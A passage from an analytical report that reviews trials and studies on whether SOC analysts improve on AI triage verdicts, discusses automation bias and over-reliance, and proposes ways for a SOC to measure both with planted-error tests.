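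| AI's accuracy alone | Share of its errors an analyst must catch, if the analyst accepts 95% of its right verdicts |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 95% |
| 97% | Impossible |

If the AI is right more than about 95.2 per cent of the time, this analyst could catch every error and still bring the score below what the AI achieves alone. An analyst who almost never overruled a correct verdict could still help, so a SOC has to measure both how often analysts overrule correct verdicts and how often they catch wrong ones.

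Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms, which can reverse the conclusion. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated analysts reviewing alerts from an automated system. Without review, the system detected 98.4 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 14.3 per cent of harmless events. When the simulated analysts reviewed every alert, false alarms fell to 0.7 per cent, but detection fell to 88.5 per cent because the analysts recognised only 90 per cent of the real attacks they reviewed. In a SOC with ten attacks among 10,000 events a day, the pair would be far more accurate than the system alone because review would prevent about 1,360 false alarms, but it would also miss about one more attack.

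The loss occurs because the analyst sees only what the AI has flagged, so they can remove false alarms but can't find an attack that the AI dismissed.

### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence on these comparisons comes from outside security. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Those papers covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people did tasks such as spotting fake reviews and classifying images. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

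On average, the human-AI pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

That average combines gains and losses. The pair beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

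If that pattern holds in a SOC, analysts help a weak model most and may make a strong one's results worse. That would seriously weaken the case for defending the analyst's role on grounds of performance. However, in more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the partners in advance. They showed a small average gain over the better partner working alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. The overall pattern is therefore evidence mainly against having a person approve or reject a complete answer, which is how many triage aids work.

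The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a performance loss when they chose among fixed options, as an analyst does when choosing a verdict, but an average gain of 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Giving people explanations or the AI's confidence had no significant effect.

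These findings may not hold in security operations. The experiments predate most work on current LLMs, and many participants were crowdworkers or students. Results varied greatly between experiments. The baseline was whichever partner, human or AI, the results showed to be better, but a SOC has to choose between them before it has those results.

More recent work on medical diagnosis is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those with only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes.

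A SOC could use this by collecting separate verdicts. Suppose an analyst is right 80 per cent of the time, an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on the right verdict for 72 per cent of alerts, agree on the wrong one for 2 per cent, and disagree on 26 per cent. If a senior analyst settles 90 per cent of the disagreements correctly, accuracy will be about 95 per cent, better than the AI alone. This requires an analyst on every alert and a senior analyst on a quarter of them, so it makes sense only for a small class of important alerts. The gain would shrink if the analyst and the AI were both missing the same fact, such as an unrecorded backup schedule.

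### Google's study of incident summaries

The most detailed study of AI drafts in security covers incident summaries rather than verdicts. When Google's analysts close an incident, they write a short summary for the people affected, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could write these summaries alone or help analysts write them. Eighteen Google analysts, 12 of them with more than ten years' experience, took part between July and December 2024. The researchers chose 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten in each of five categories, and gave the investigation notes to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now old.

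First, 15 analysts compared the original human summary of an incident with the AI's, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61 per cent) and the AI's in the other 83. They reported that the AI had left out important details in 35 per cent of cases and got facts wrong in 42 per cent. One AI summary falsely stated that the team was working with a manufacturer. Analysts preferred the human version most strongly for malware incidents (79 per cent) and were evenly divided on phishing and cryptocurrency mining. The human summaries also had faults, and one participant complained of "many hallucinations" in a text that a person had written.

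Next, 15 analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing an AI draft and the rest from scratch. They typically changed about a quarter of the draft. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208). The analysts probably spent much of that time reading about an unfamiliar incident, which they would not need to do if they had just investigated it. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48 per cent of the drafts and harder for 17 per cent.

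Finally, two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier stages compared the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77 per cent) and the original in 17 (11 per cent), and rated the other 17 about equal.

At face value, analysts and AI together wrote better summaries than analysts alone, who wrote better ones than the AI alone. That would match the gains Vaccaro and colleagues found where people outperform the AI and the task is to create something. But analysts had written the original summaries during ordinary work, perhaps with other incidents waiting. The edited drafts came from an experiment whose participants had instructions on what a good summary contains and knew that researchers would read the result. Participants also wrote 67 summaries from a blank page under the same conditions, which would have allowed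 a fairer test. Kramer and colleagues used these to compare writing times but left them out of the final comparison of quality. They also did not compare the edited drafts directly with the unedited ones.

The edited drafts were also about 30 per cent longer than the originals, which may have made them look more thorough. The study is good evidence that analysts could turn a flawed draft from a 2024 model into a summary their colleagues liked, but much weaker evidence that the AI caused the improvement. It also can't show whether a current model's drafts would still need the editing.

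### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft has tested its own assistant, Security Copilot, on far more people in two trials, which it published in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024). In each trial, participants investigated two invented incidents, a ransomware attack and an email fraud, in Microsoft's security software. Half of them, chosen at random, also had Copilot. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary, which an LLM marked by counting how many of 15 key facts it contained.

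| | Novices | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 | 147 |
| Date | October 2023 | December 2023 to January 2024 |
| Score out of 15 without Copilot | 7.15 | 9.07 |
| Score out of 15 with Copilot | 9.67 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in summary without Copilot | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Key facts in summary with Copilot | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Estimated time saved at equal accuracy | 26% | 23% |

Random assignment makes these trials much better evidence than a survey of satisfied customers. Copilot helped novices substantially and experienced staff a little. It clearly raised experienced staff's accuracy only on the questions about malicious scripts. It slowed them by about 26 per cent in choosing a response to the attack, possibly because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

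The conditions favoured Copilot. Microsoft designed the questions around what Copilot could do, as the researchers acknowledge, and gave experienced staff none of their usual tools. The LLM that marked the summaries was not told to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with ten correct facts and three invented ones would have scored ten. Invented facts were the fault that most troubled Google's analysts.

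The trials did not test Copilot alone, although doing so would have taken almost no extra work. Copilot wrote its own incident summary, which participants could paste in unchanged, so the researchers could have marked that text too. Its score would be useful to know because novices with Copilot included about 50% more facts than experienced staff with Copilot. Perhaps the novices pasted in more of its text, and the experts' editing removed facts that the marking scheme rewarded. The two trials took place months apart, so other explanations are possible.

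Participants also overestimated the time they saved. The novices said that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it finished only five minutes later. Some people in that group had given up, which explains part of the gap. The gap is still a good reason to time the work rather than ask participants how much time they saved, and it casts further doubt on the time saving estimated at the university SOC.

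*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a related Microsoft trial that found a 35 per cent improvement in accuracy and a 30 per cent reduction in time. Its participants solved problems with sign-ins and devices, so the result is weak evidence about triage.

Microsoft has also studied customers' own operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that organisations that adopted generative AI resolved incidents about 30 per cent faster than the comparison would predict. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) linked adoption to fewer alerts per incident and a lower chance that an incident would be reopened. Unlike the trials, these studies describe real work, but nobody assigned the tool at random. An organisation that buys an AI aid may also have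 hired more analysts or tidied up its detection rules that year. The researchers say they can't conclude that the AI caused the improvement because of such hidden differences. A SOC can also shorten its resolution time by closing tickets quickly, whether or not it closes them correctly. The number of reopened incidents is a better sign of quality, but it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

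### A phishing trial that allows both comparisons

A later Microsoft trial comes closest to testing whether an analyst improves on the AI. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 outside security analysts to each judge a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it labeled malicious at the front of the queue. A third had the same order but did not know that an agent had produced it. Analysts earned more money for being fast and accurate.

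On the original 93 emails, the agent made no mistakes. To see how analysts would handle errors, Bono planted some by reversing the verdict and attaching a plausible but false explanation. Each queue had one malicious email that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. The trial had no separate AI-alone group, but the agent's score follows from the design, since it was right on 23 of 25 emails. Analysts who used the agent were right on 88 per cent of the malicious emails it had identified and 86 per cent of the harmless ones. They caught 54 per cent of its planted misses and 46 per cent of its planted false alarms. Those rates, with the corresponding ones for the analysts who worked alone, give these averages for each queue:

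| | Malicious emails found, of 5 | Harmless emails flagged, of 20 | Right verdicts, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 4.1 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 23.0 |
| Analysts with the agent, judging every email | 4.1 | 3.2 | 20.9 |
| Analysts with the agent, judging only the emails it flagged | 3.5 | 0.5 | 23.0 |

The agent made the analysts much more accurate, yet analysts who judged every email did worse than the agent alone. They found about as many malicious emails as the agent did but flagged three times as many harmless ones. Even if they had caught both planted errors, they would have averaged 21.9 correct verdicts, because they overruled the agent on about three emails that it had judged correctly.

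When analysts judge only the emails the agent flags, they make as many errors in total as the agent alone, but the errors are different. They remove about half of the false alarms but also discard 12 per cent of the malicious emails the agent had correctly found. Bono gave four points for each malicious email judged correctly and one for each harmless one, because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. By that scoring, the agent alone earns 35 points out of 40, and analysts earn about 33 whichever way they use it.

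Bono draws a different conclusion, because the paper mainly compares analysts who have the agent with analysts who don't. Bono recommends letting the agent close emails it judges harmless and having people review the rest, which is how Microsoft's product works. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. About 83 per cent of the gain came from full automation, because analysts didn't read the emails the agent had closed, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

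Several features of the trial could have changed the result. The participants did not work at Microsoft, so they lacked the local knowledge that often settles a case. A Microsoft analyst might have recognised that a strange-looking message came from the company's own payroll team. The participants also spent less than a minute on each email and had a financial reason to hurry. On the other hand, the planted misses were easy for people, as analysts without the agent got 83 per cent of them right. An agent's natural mistakes may be on emails that people also find hard, in which case human review would help less than it did here.

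Like Bono's result, the financial case favours less human review. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) simulated the costs and savings of LLMs in a SOC, including the time analysts spend checking output and redoing failed tasks. Most of the simulated configurations lost money. For the most accurate models, full autonomy raised the investment a SOC could justify from about 10 per cent of its operating costs to between 80 and 90 per cent. Removing only the cost of redoing work raised it to 20 per cent. But the model assumes that the quality of the finished work stays at the human level, so it includes the hours saved by dropping a check but not the attacks the check might have caught. A manager who reads only the financial result could remove a review without knowing it was useful.

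### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, tested Dropzone AI's commercial agent in July and August 2025. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the CSA and supported the project, but Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states that the company had no influence on the content. The researchers randomly assigned 148 people with experience of SOC work or incident response to investigate two simulated alerts with either Dropzone or ordinary tools. One alert concerned access to cloud storage, and the other a series of failed logins.

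"Accuracy" meant correctly deciding whether the case needed further action. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97 per cent of Dropzone users were right about the storage alert, compared with 68 per cent of those without the agent. For the logins, the figures were 85 and 63 per cent. Dropzone users also finished 45 per cent faster on the storage alert and 61 per cent faster on the logins. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives much higher accuracy figures for the people without the agent, 86 and 81 per cent, which would shrink the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points. The association's figures are probably right, because they match its headline of "22–29%" greater accuracy if that means percentage points.

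Even so, two alerts are a very small test. The association describes both as escalated cases in which a person has to confirm a malicious finding. If the right answer was "take action" both times, a program that always recommended action would have scored 100 per cent. Testing 148 people on two cases shows how much people vary, but it provides very little evidence of how the agent performs on the hundreds of kinds of alert in a real queue.

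The association's summaries also omit the agent's own verdicts. If the agent was right about both alerts, 3 per cent of its users wrongly overruled it on the first and 15 per cent on the second. If it was wrong about the logins, 85 per cent of its users caught the error, which would be a remarkable result. The accuracy figure for the logins would be the same in both cases.

Both groups investigated the storage alert first, then covered fewer of the seven expected steps on the login alert. The drop was 29 per cent without the agent and 16 per cent with it, which the association attributes to fatigue. The login alert may also have been harder, or the agent may have suited it better. Randomising the order of the alerts would have helped to separate these explanations.

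The two groups were about equally confident, averaging 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, even though people without the agent were wrong about a third of the time. Confidence therefore does not indicate accuracy here, which weakens Virtualization Review's interpretation of the similar ratings as a sign that users did not over-rely on the agent.

### How current models do alone

Most of the human trials used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models do far better by themselves. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well three models separate true alerts from false ones. On 100 alerts, half of them real, GPT-4o-mini (2024) was right on 75 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) on 96 per cent. On a second set of 35 alerts, the scores were 51 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 89 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 97 per cent for GPT-5.

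Nearly all the improvement on the second set came from harmless alerts. The old model correctly dismissed 14 of 30 and GPT-5 dismissed all 30, but each of the three models found four of the five attacks. With only five attacks, the true detection rate could be from below 30 per cent to above 99. The sets also come from public collections of network traffic, one from 2017, which include none of a SOC's local exceptions. The results support the claim that models are improving quickly at classification, but they are weak evidence of how many real attacks an up-to-date model would miss.

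*SIR-Bench* is more informative because it is larger and requires an investigation. Its agent detected a higher share of attacks than experienced analysts typically do, and it rejected 73 per cent of false alarms, within their usual range of 70 to 80 per cent. But the human figures come from operational records, and no analysts judged the same cases.

The formula for the pair's accuracy suggests that human review of an agent like this one would be more useful for clearing up false alarms than for catching missed attacks, although people often defend it as a last protection against missed attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the agent would find 971 and miss 29. A reviewer who wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of the 971 would lose about 49, which is more than the 29 available to recover. Out of 1,000 harmless alerts, the agent would dismiss 734 and escalate 266. A reviewer who wrongly escalated 5 per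 cent of the 734 would add about 37 false alarms, but could make up for them by removing 14 per cent of the 266.

The gap between AIDA and the common agent designs in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* shows that the surrounding software can matter as much as the model. A SOC therefore cannot assume that a product will match the accuracy reported for its underlying model. Choosing the right label also doesn't guarantee sensible action. In *OpenSec* (2026), which plants misleading evidence in simulated incidents, GPT-5.2 began containing the attack at the fourth step, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70 per cent of the episode first.

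Ndichu and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical SOC work. Their conclusion is fair, because no benchmark has shown an agent to be reliable across a real SOC's alerts. But the evidence that analysts improve on a strong agent's verdicts is no stronger. If a SOC keeps its analysts because it believes analysts and AI perform best together, it is relying on a result that published trials have not established.

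### A trial that a SOC could run

A SOC can make both comparisons itself with ten analysts, a few hundred past alerts and about three working days of each analyst's time.

The AI first judges every alert alone, and the team saves its verdicts and drafts. Two analysts then review each alert without the AI, and two others review it with the saved draft, so no analyst sees the same alert twice. Each analyst reviews half of their alerts with the draft and half without, in random order, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. If the SOC is considering letting the AI close some alerts, it can use the same data to calculate how well that would work, as Bono did, by using the AI's verdict for the alerts an analyst would not have reviewed.

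The team needs to know the right answer for each alert (the ground truth), and the verdict on the old ticket is not good enough. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts from one SOC marked the same queue of 2,000 alerts. One escalated 62 per cent of them, another 24 per cent and the third 17 per cent, and their agreement was close to chance. The researchers infer that unsorted queues are hard to judge consistently. Speed is another likely cause, since four analysts made 13,798 decisions in eight sessions of about 45 minutes, which is less than two seconds per alert.

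The best test cases have answers that came from outside triage: attacks by the organisation's own red team, confirmed break-ins, and harmless activity that the device's owner has explained. For the rest, two senior analysts should investigate separately, with plenty of time and no access to the AI's draft. Where they still disagree, the team should keep the alert and report it separately, because dropping the hard cases would inflate everyone's scores.

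The evidence must also date from the time of the alert. An address unknown in March may appear on threat lists by September, and an AI that looks it up in September will seem more accurate than it would have been in March. For the same reason, the AI should not have access to the old tickets for the test alerts.

**Sample size.** The pair and the AI alone differ only where an analyst overrules the AI. Let x be the share of all alerts on which the analyst corrects a mistake, and y the share on which the analyst spoils a right verdict. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team needs roughly

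n = 7.85(x + y)/(x − y)²

reviewed decisions. If analysts correct 7 per cent and spoil 2 per cent, that is about 280. In the example of the AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, analysts correct 3 per cent and spoil 4.5 per cent, and the number is about 2,600. Most SOCs could not afford that, but they also have little reason to care about a difference of 1.5 points in overall accuracy.

Decisions by one analyst tend to resemble one another, so 280 decisions by ten people contain less information than 280 by 280 different people. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of decisions per analyst and r measures how similar they are. With r at 0.02, each of the ten analysts would have to review about 64 alerts with the AI, or 640 decisions in all. They would also have to make 640 decisions without it, and the whole trial would use 320 different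 alerts. At ten minutes per decision, this would take each analyst about 21 hours. That is a minimum, because two analysts' decisions on the same alert also resemble each other. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation*, a test of whether AI-selected queues helped analysts depended on 22 escalations, too few to give it more than about an 18 per cent chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for.

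A random sample of 320 alerts would probably contain no attacks, so the team should include around 60 attacks of the kinds it fears most. It should also add extra alerts that the AI is known to have got wrong. Real mistakes are better than planted ones because they show what the AI's errors look like. The team can then work out the error rate for each group and weight it by how common that group is in the live queue. A test in which one alert in five is an attack may make analysts more suspicious than usual, so it is worth checking the result later by hiding a few harmless simulated attacks in their ordinary work.

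**Outcomes.** The main results should be missed attacks and false alarms, counted separately and then combined using the SOC's own estimate of what each one costs. The team should fix those estimates before it sees the data. It should also record:

- the time from opening an alert to closing it, including all checking;
- how many right verdicts the analysts spoiled and how many wrong ones they corrected, for each type of alert;
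- whether the analyst can name the fact that settled the case, which matters if the analyst is supposed to answer for the decision.

Whether analysts improve on the AI may depend on the type of alert. They might improve its verdicts on suspicious logins, where they can phone the account's owner, but worsen its verdicts on phishing. When the model changes, the team can rerun the AI-alone condition on the saved alerts in a day. It should then repeat the reviewed condition on at least the alerts where the new model's verdict differs from the old one's, since analysts who were good at catching the old model's mistakes may not catch the new one's.

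## Detecting and limiting over-reliance

An analyst who reviews an aid's verdicts can protect a SOC only from the mistakes they notice. Automation researchers call it an error of commission when someone follows wrong advice, such as disabling the finance manager's account because the aid labeled her business trip a break-in, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem that the aid did not flag. The two overlap in triage, since an analyst who accepts a "benign" verdict on an attack has both followed wrong advice and missed the attack. Counting false "benign" and false "malicious" verdicts separately is more useful, because people may not catch them equally often.

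### Why people stop checking

An aid that is rarely wrong gives analysts little reason to check it. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, about one in 19,000 of the alerts that the aid closed came from an attack. An analyst who reread 50 closed alerts a day would work 380 days, on average, before coming across a mistake, and until then checking would seem like a waste of time.

Time pressure adds to this. A standard explanation of *automation bias* comes from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and military work. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it, people have limited attention and skip independent checks most often when their mental load is high. A SOC analyst with forty alerts waiting is under that kind of load.

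Rare attacks are also harder to spot. In an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, participants did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced it by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". A better automatic filter lets fewer attacks reach people, which makes people worse at catching those that get through.

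An AI aid raises the share of attacks among the alerts it flags and lowers it among those it closes. In the example, attacks make up 0.1 per cent of all alerts, 1.9 per cent of flagged alerts and 0.005 per cent of closed ones. The prevalence effect should therefore ease for an analyst who reads flagged alerts and become severe for one who checks closed ones. This is another reason to doubt that human review protects against missed attacks.

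People seem to miss rare threats partly because rarity makes them reluctant to raise the alarm. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) studied this at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, in *Characterizing Human Performance*. Participants searched 1,000 images for a perfect letter T among Ls. Depending on the condition, the T appeared in half of the images, a tenth, a hundredth or only the last one. The researchers separately measured how well people could tell images with a T from those without, and how strongly they leaned towards answering "no threat". In a second experiment, 12 people watched videos from a simulated perimeter fence. The videos were too easy to measure detection properly, but the expected lean towards "no threat" still appeared. Speed and colleagues also cite searches in which targets made up 0.078 per cent of cases and people found fewer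 than 27 per cent of the targets.

Some of that reluctance is sensible. Let b be the base rate, M the cost of missing an attack and E the cost of a needless escalation. To keep expected costs down, an analyst should escalate when

P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | harmless) > (1 − b)E / (bM).

If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, and a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the evidence has to favour an attack by 999 to 1 to justify treating an alert as one. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, roughly even evidence is enough. Analysts go wrong when they account for how rare attacks are but not for how much harm a miss does.

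Analysts may catch moderately rare attacks about as often as common ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had 51 people, recruited mostly through a university, judge 50 "impossible traveller" alerts each. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The median participant caught 83 per cent of the attacks in the first group and 86 per cent in the second. The mean rates were 78 and 69 per cent, and because each person in the second group saw only seven attacks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in detection. The second group also took 40 per cent longer.

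The second group's precision (the share of escalations that were right) was also lower, with a median of 33 per cent compared with 80 per cent for the first group, but this does not show worse judgement. Attacks were rarer among the second group's alerts, so people with the first group's average detection and false alarm rates would have had a precision of about 39 per cent on those alerts, slightly below the second group's average of 42 per cent.

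The same paper reviews experiments in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time tended to comply with it at about that rate. This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are false. Someone who follows a 75 per cent reliable aid on a random three quarters of occasions, and does the opposite on the rest, will be right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for someone who always follows it. When people can't check alarms, they tend to obey all of them or ignore all of them. So an aid that doesn't show its evidence can produce over-reliance in one analyst and under-reliance in another.

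### Security experiments with wrong advice

The best measurement of over-reliance comes from the planted errors in Bono's phishing trial. Some analysts judged the same emails without the agent, so the trial shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without the agent | Analysts wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "harmless" | 17% | 46% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 48% | 54% |
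| Rightly "harmless" | 35% | 14% |
| Rightly "malicious" | 18% | 12% |

The agent's false "malicious" verdicts may have misled few analysts. Analysts accepted 54 per cent of these verdicts, but 48 per cent of the analysts who never saw a verdict also thought those emails were malicious. The false "harmless" verdicts did more damage, raising the share of missed attacks by 29 percentage points.

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts but were less careful with "harmless" ones. That may be true, but each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, which makes the sample small for such a comparison. By a simple calculation, the true effect of false "harmless" verdicts could plausibly range from a rise of 12 points to a rise of 46, and that of false "malicious" ones from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 25. The trial shows that false "harmless" verdicts misled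 analysts, but not conclusively that they did so more than false "malicious" ones.

Some deference was also reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that about 95 per cent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "malicious" ones were right. The analysts did not skip the work either. Those with the agent spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes for those without it. The paper's timing table is labelled in seconds, but its figures add up only if they are minutes, at about 50 minutes for a queue of 25 emails, or roughly two minutes each.

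In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) counted how often people changed their minds. In one task, 34 people from mixed backgrounds judged three emails alone and three with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. In the other task, 24 people with computer science training judged two records of network traffic alone and two with GPT-4. None of the participants was a professional analyst, and both models are now old.

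| | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to match right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

The advice helped far more often than it hurt, and people under-relied on it more often than they over-relied on it. But GPT-4 was wrong in only 13 per cent of the traffic cases, which would be six of the 48. If so, wrong advice may have overturned a right answer in five of those six cases. In the email task, definite wording multiplied the odds that people followed the advice by about 4.8 (a regression coefficient of 1.57). This applied to wrong answers as well as right ones.

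Ordinary users can be easier to mislead. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with the help of a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. Eight people followed all of the bad advice, four followed some and three followed none. People resisted most when the advice clashed with something they already knew, as with turning off the screen lock. They tended to accept the antivirus advice because they already believed its false justification, that one program might catch what another missed.

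These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers told participants to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice, and participants had no internet access to check it. Some may have followed the advice more because they were told to than because they trusted it. The finding about prior knowledge is still useful because it suggests that analysts will catch errors about systems they know but miss errors about unfamiliar ones, where they need the most help.

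*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) comes closest to ordinary triage. Participants, not all of them SOC analysts, worked through a stream of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Some accepted its recommendations more and more quickly as the session went on. Others saw an early error and kept overruling the tool even after it improved. Assertive wording also increased acceptance. However, the paper does not report the number of participants or any rates. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, everyone met the early errors at the same point, and the experiment cannot show that those errors caused the difference between the two groups.

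### Did LLM help benefit only the resilient?

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) found that LLM help improved security decisions for some people and not for others (reported by Help Net Security, 19 September 2025). Twenty-one master's students with a cybersecurity background did six tasks, including recognising phishing, ranking passwords and interpreting suspicious logins. Eleven worked without AI and ten could use any LLM. The LLM group did better on most of the easy and medium tasks. On one legitimate email, 88 per cent of the LLM group answered correctly, against 18 per cent of the others. On a hard question about matching defences to threats, several LLM users chose the wrong defence.

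All participants also answered six questions about their psychological resilience, or how well they recover from stress. In the LLM group, resilience and accuracy were strongly correlated (r = 0.86). Without AI, the correlation was weaker (r = 0.49) and could have been due to chance. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that LLMs amplify the performance of resilient people and may lead others to over-rely on them.

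A sample of ten people is weak support for that conclusion. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14). The LLM group's resilience scores also had a standard deviation of only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so all ten must have scored within three points of the average, and the strong correlation depends on tiny differences in a questionnaire. The study never measured how often anyone accepted wrong advice, so it can't show who over-relied. Choosing or training analysts based on this result would be a mistake.

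### The experiment nobody has run in a SOC

Larger experiments exist outside security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The report also finds evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

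*Adjust for Trust* (2025) repeatedly asked people how much they trusted an AI and compared their ratings with what they did next. When trust was higher, people accepted more of the AI's advice (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95) and over-relied on it more (0.50 to 0.78). Over-reliance peaked at trust ratings of 9 and 10. These correlations use averages at each trust level, which hide the variation between individual decisions, so a trust questionnaire would predict a particular analyst's mistakes much less accurately.

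None of this shows how often professional analysts accept a wrong verdict in their own SOC, on their own systems, when attacks are as rare as they are in practice. Bono's trial used professionals, but one email in five was malicious and the participants didn't know the company. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* reports that few studies examine how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions. Thurner and colleagues, whose interviewees feared over-reliance more than hallucination, propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while the researchers vary whether it shows its reasoning, its sources or its confidence. Until someone runs such an experiment, each SOC has to measure how often its own analysts accept wrong verdicts.

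### A planted-error test

Three measurements are enough to start with:

- the share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept;
- the share of right verdicts that they reject;
- the time they spend checking, and whether they open the record that settles the case.

The rate at which analysts accept wrong verdicts is misleading without the rate at which they reject right ones. An analyst who rejects everything will never accept a wrong verdict, and the reviewer who lowered an AI's accuracy from 90 to 88.5 per cent did so by rejecting too many right ones. Review time is ambiguous by itself, because a slow analyst may be checking carefully or may have been interrupted. Comparing the time spent on right and wrong verdicts is more informative. If analysts spend no longer on the wrong ones, they probably suspected nothing.

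To run the test, a senior analyst takes past alerts with known answers, gives some of them a wrong verdict and a plausible explanation, and mixes them into the queue. The best wrong verdicts to use are the aid's own past mistakes. Because the cases are old, no live attack goes unattended, but the senior analyst must be able to stop anyone who is about to disable a real account. Other analysts should judge the same alerts without the aid, as a comparison group. In Bono's results, nearly all of the apparent over-reliance on false "malicious" verdicts disappeared once there was such a group.

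An analyst who catches 6 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 54 per cent. A colleague who catches 10 of 20 has an interval of about 27 to 73 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that the team can't tell which analyst is more careful, and a manager who used the scores in an appraisal might be rewarding luck.

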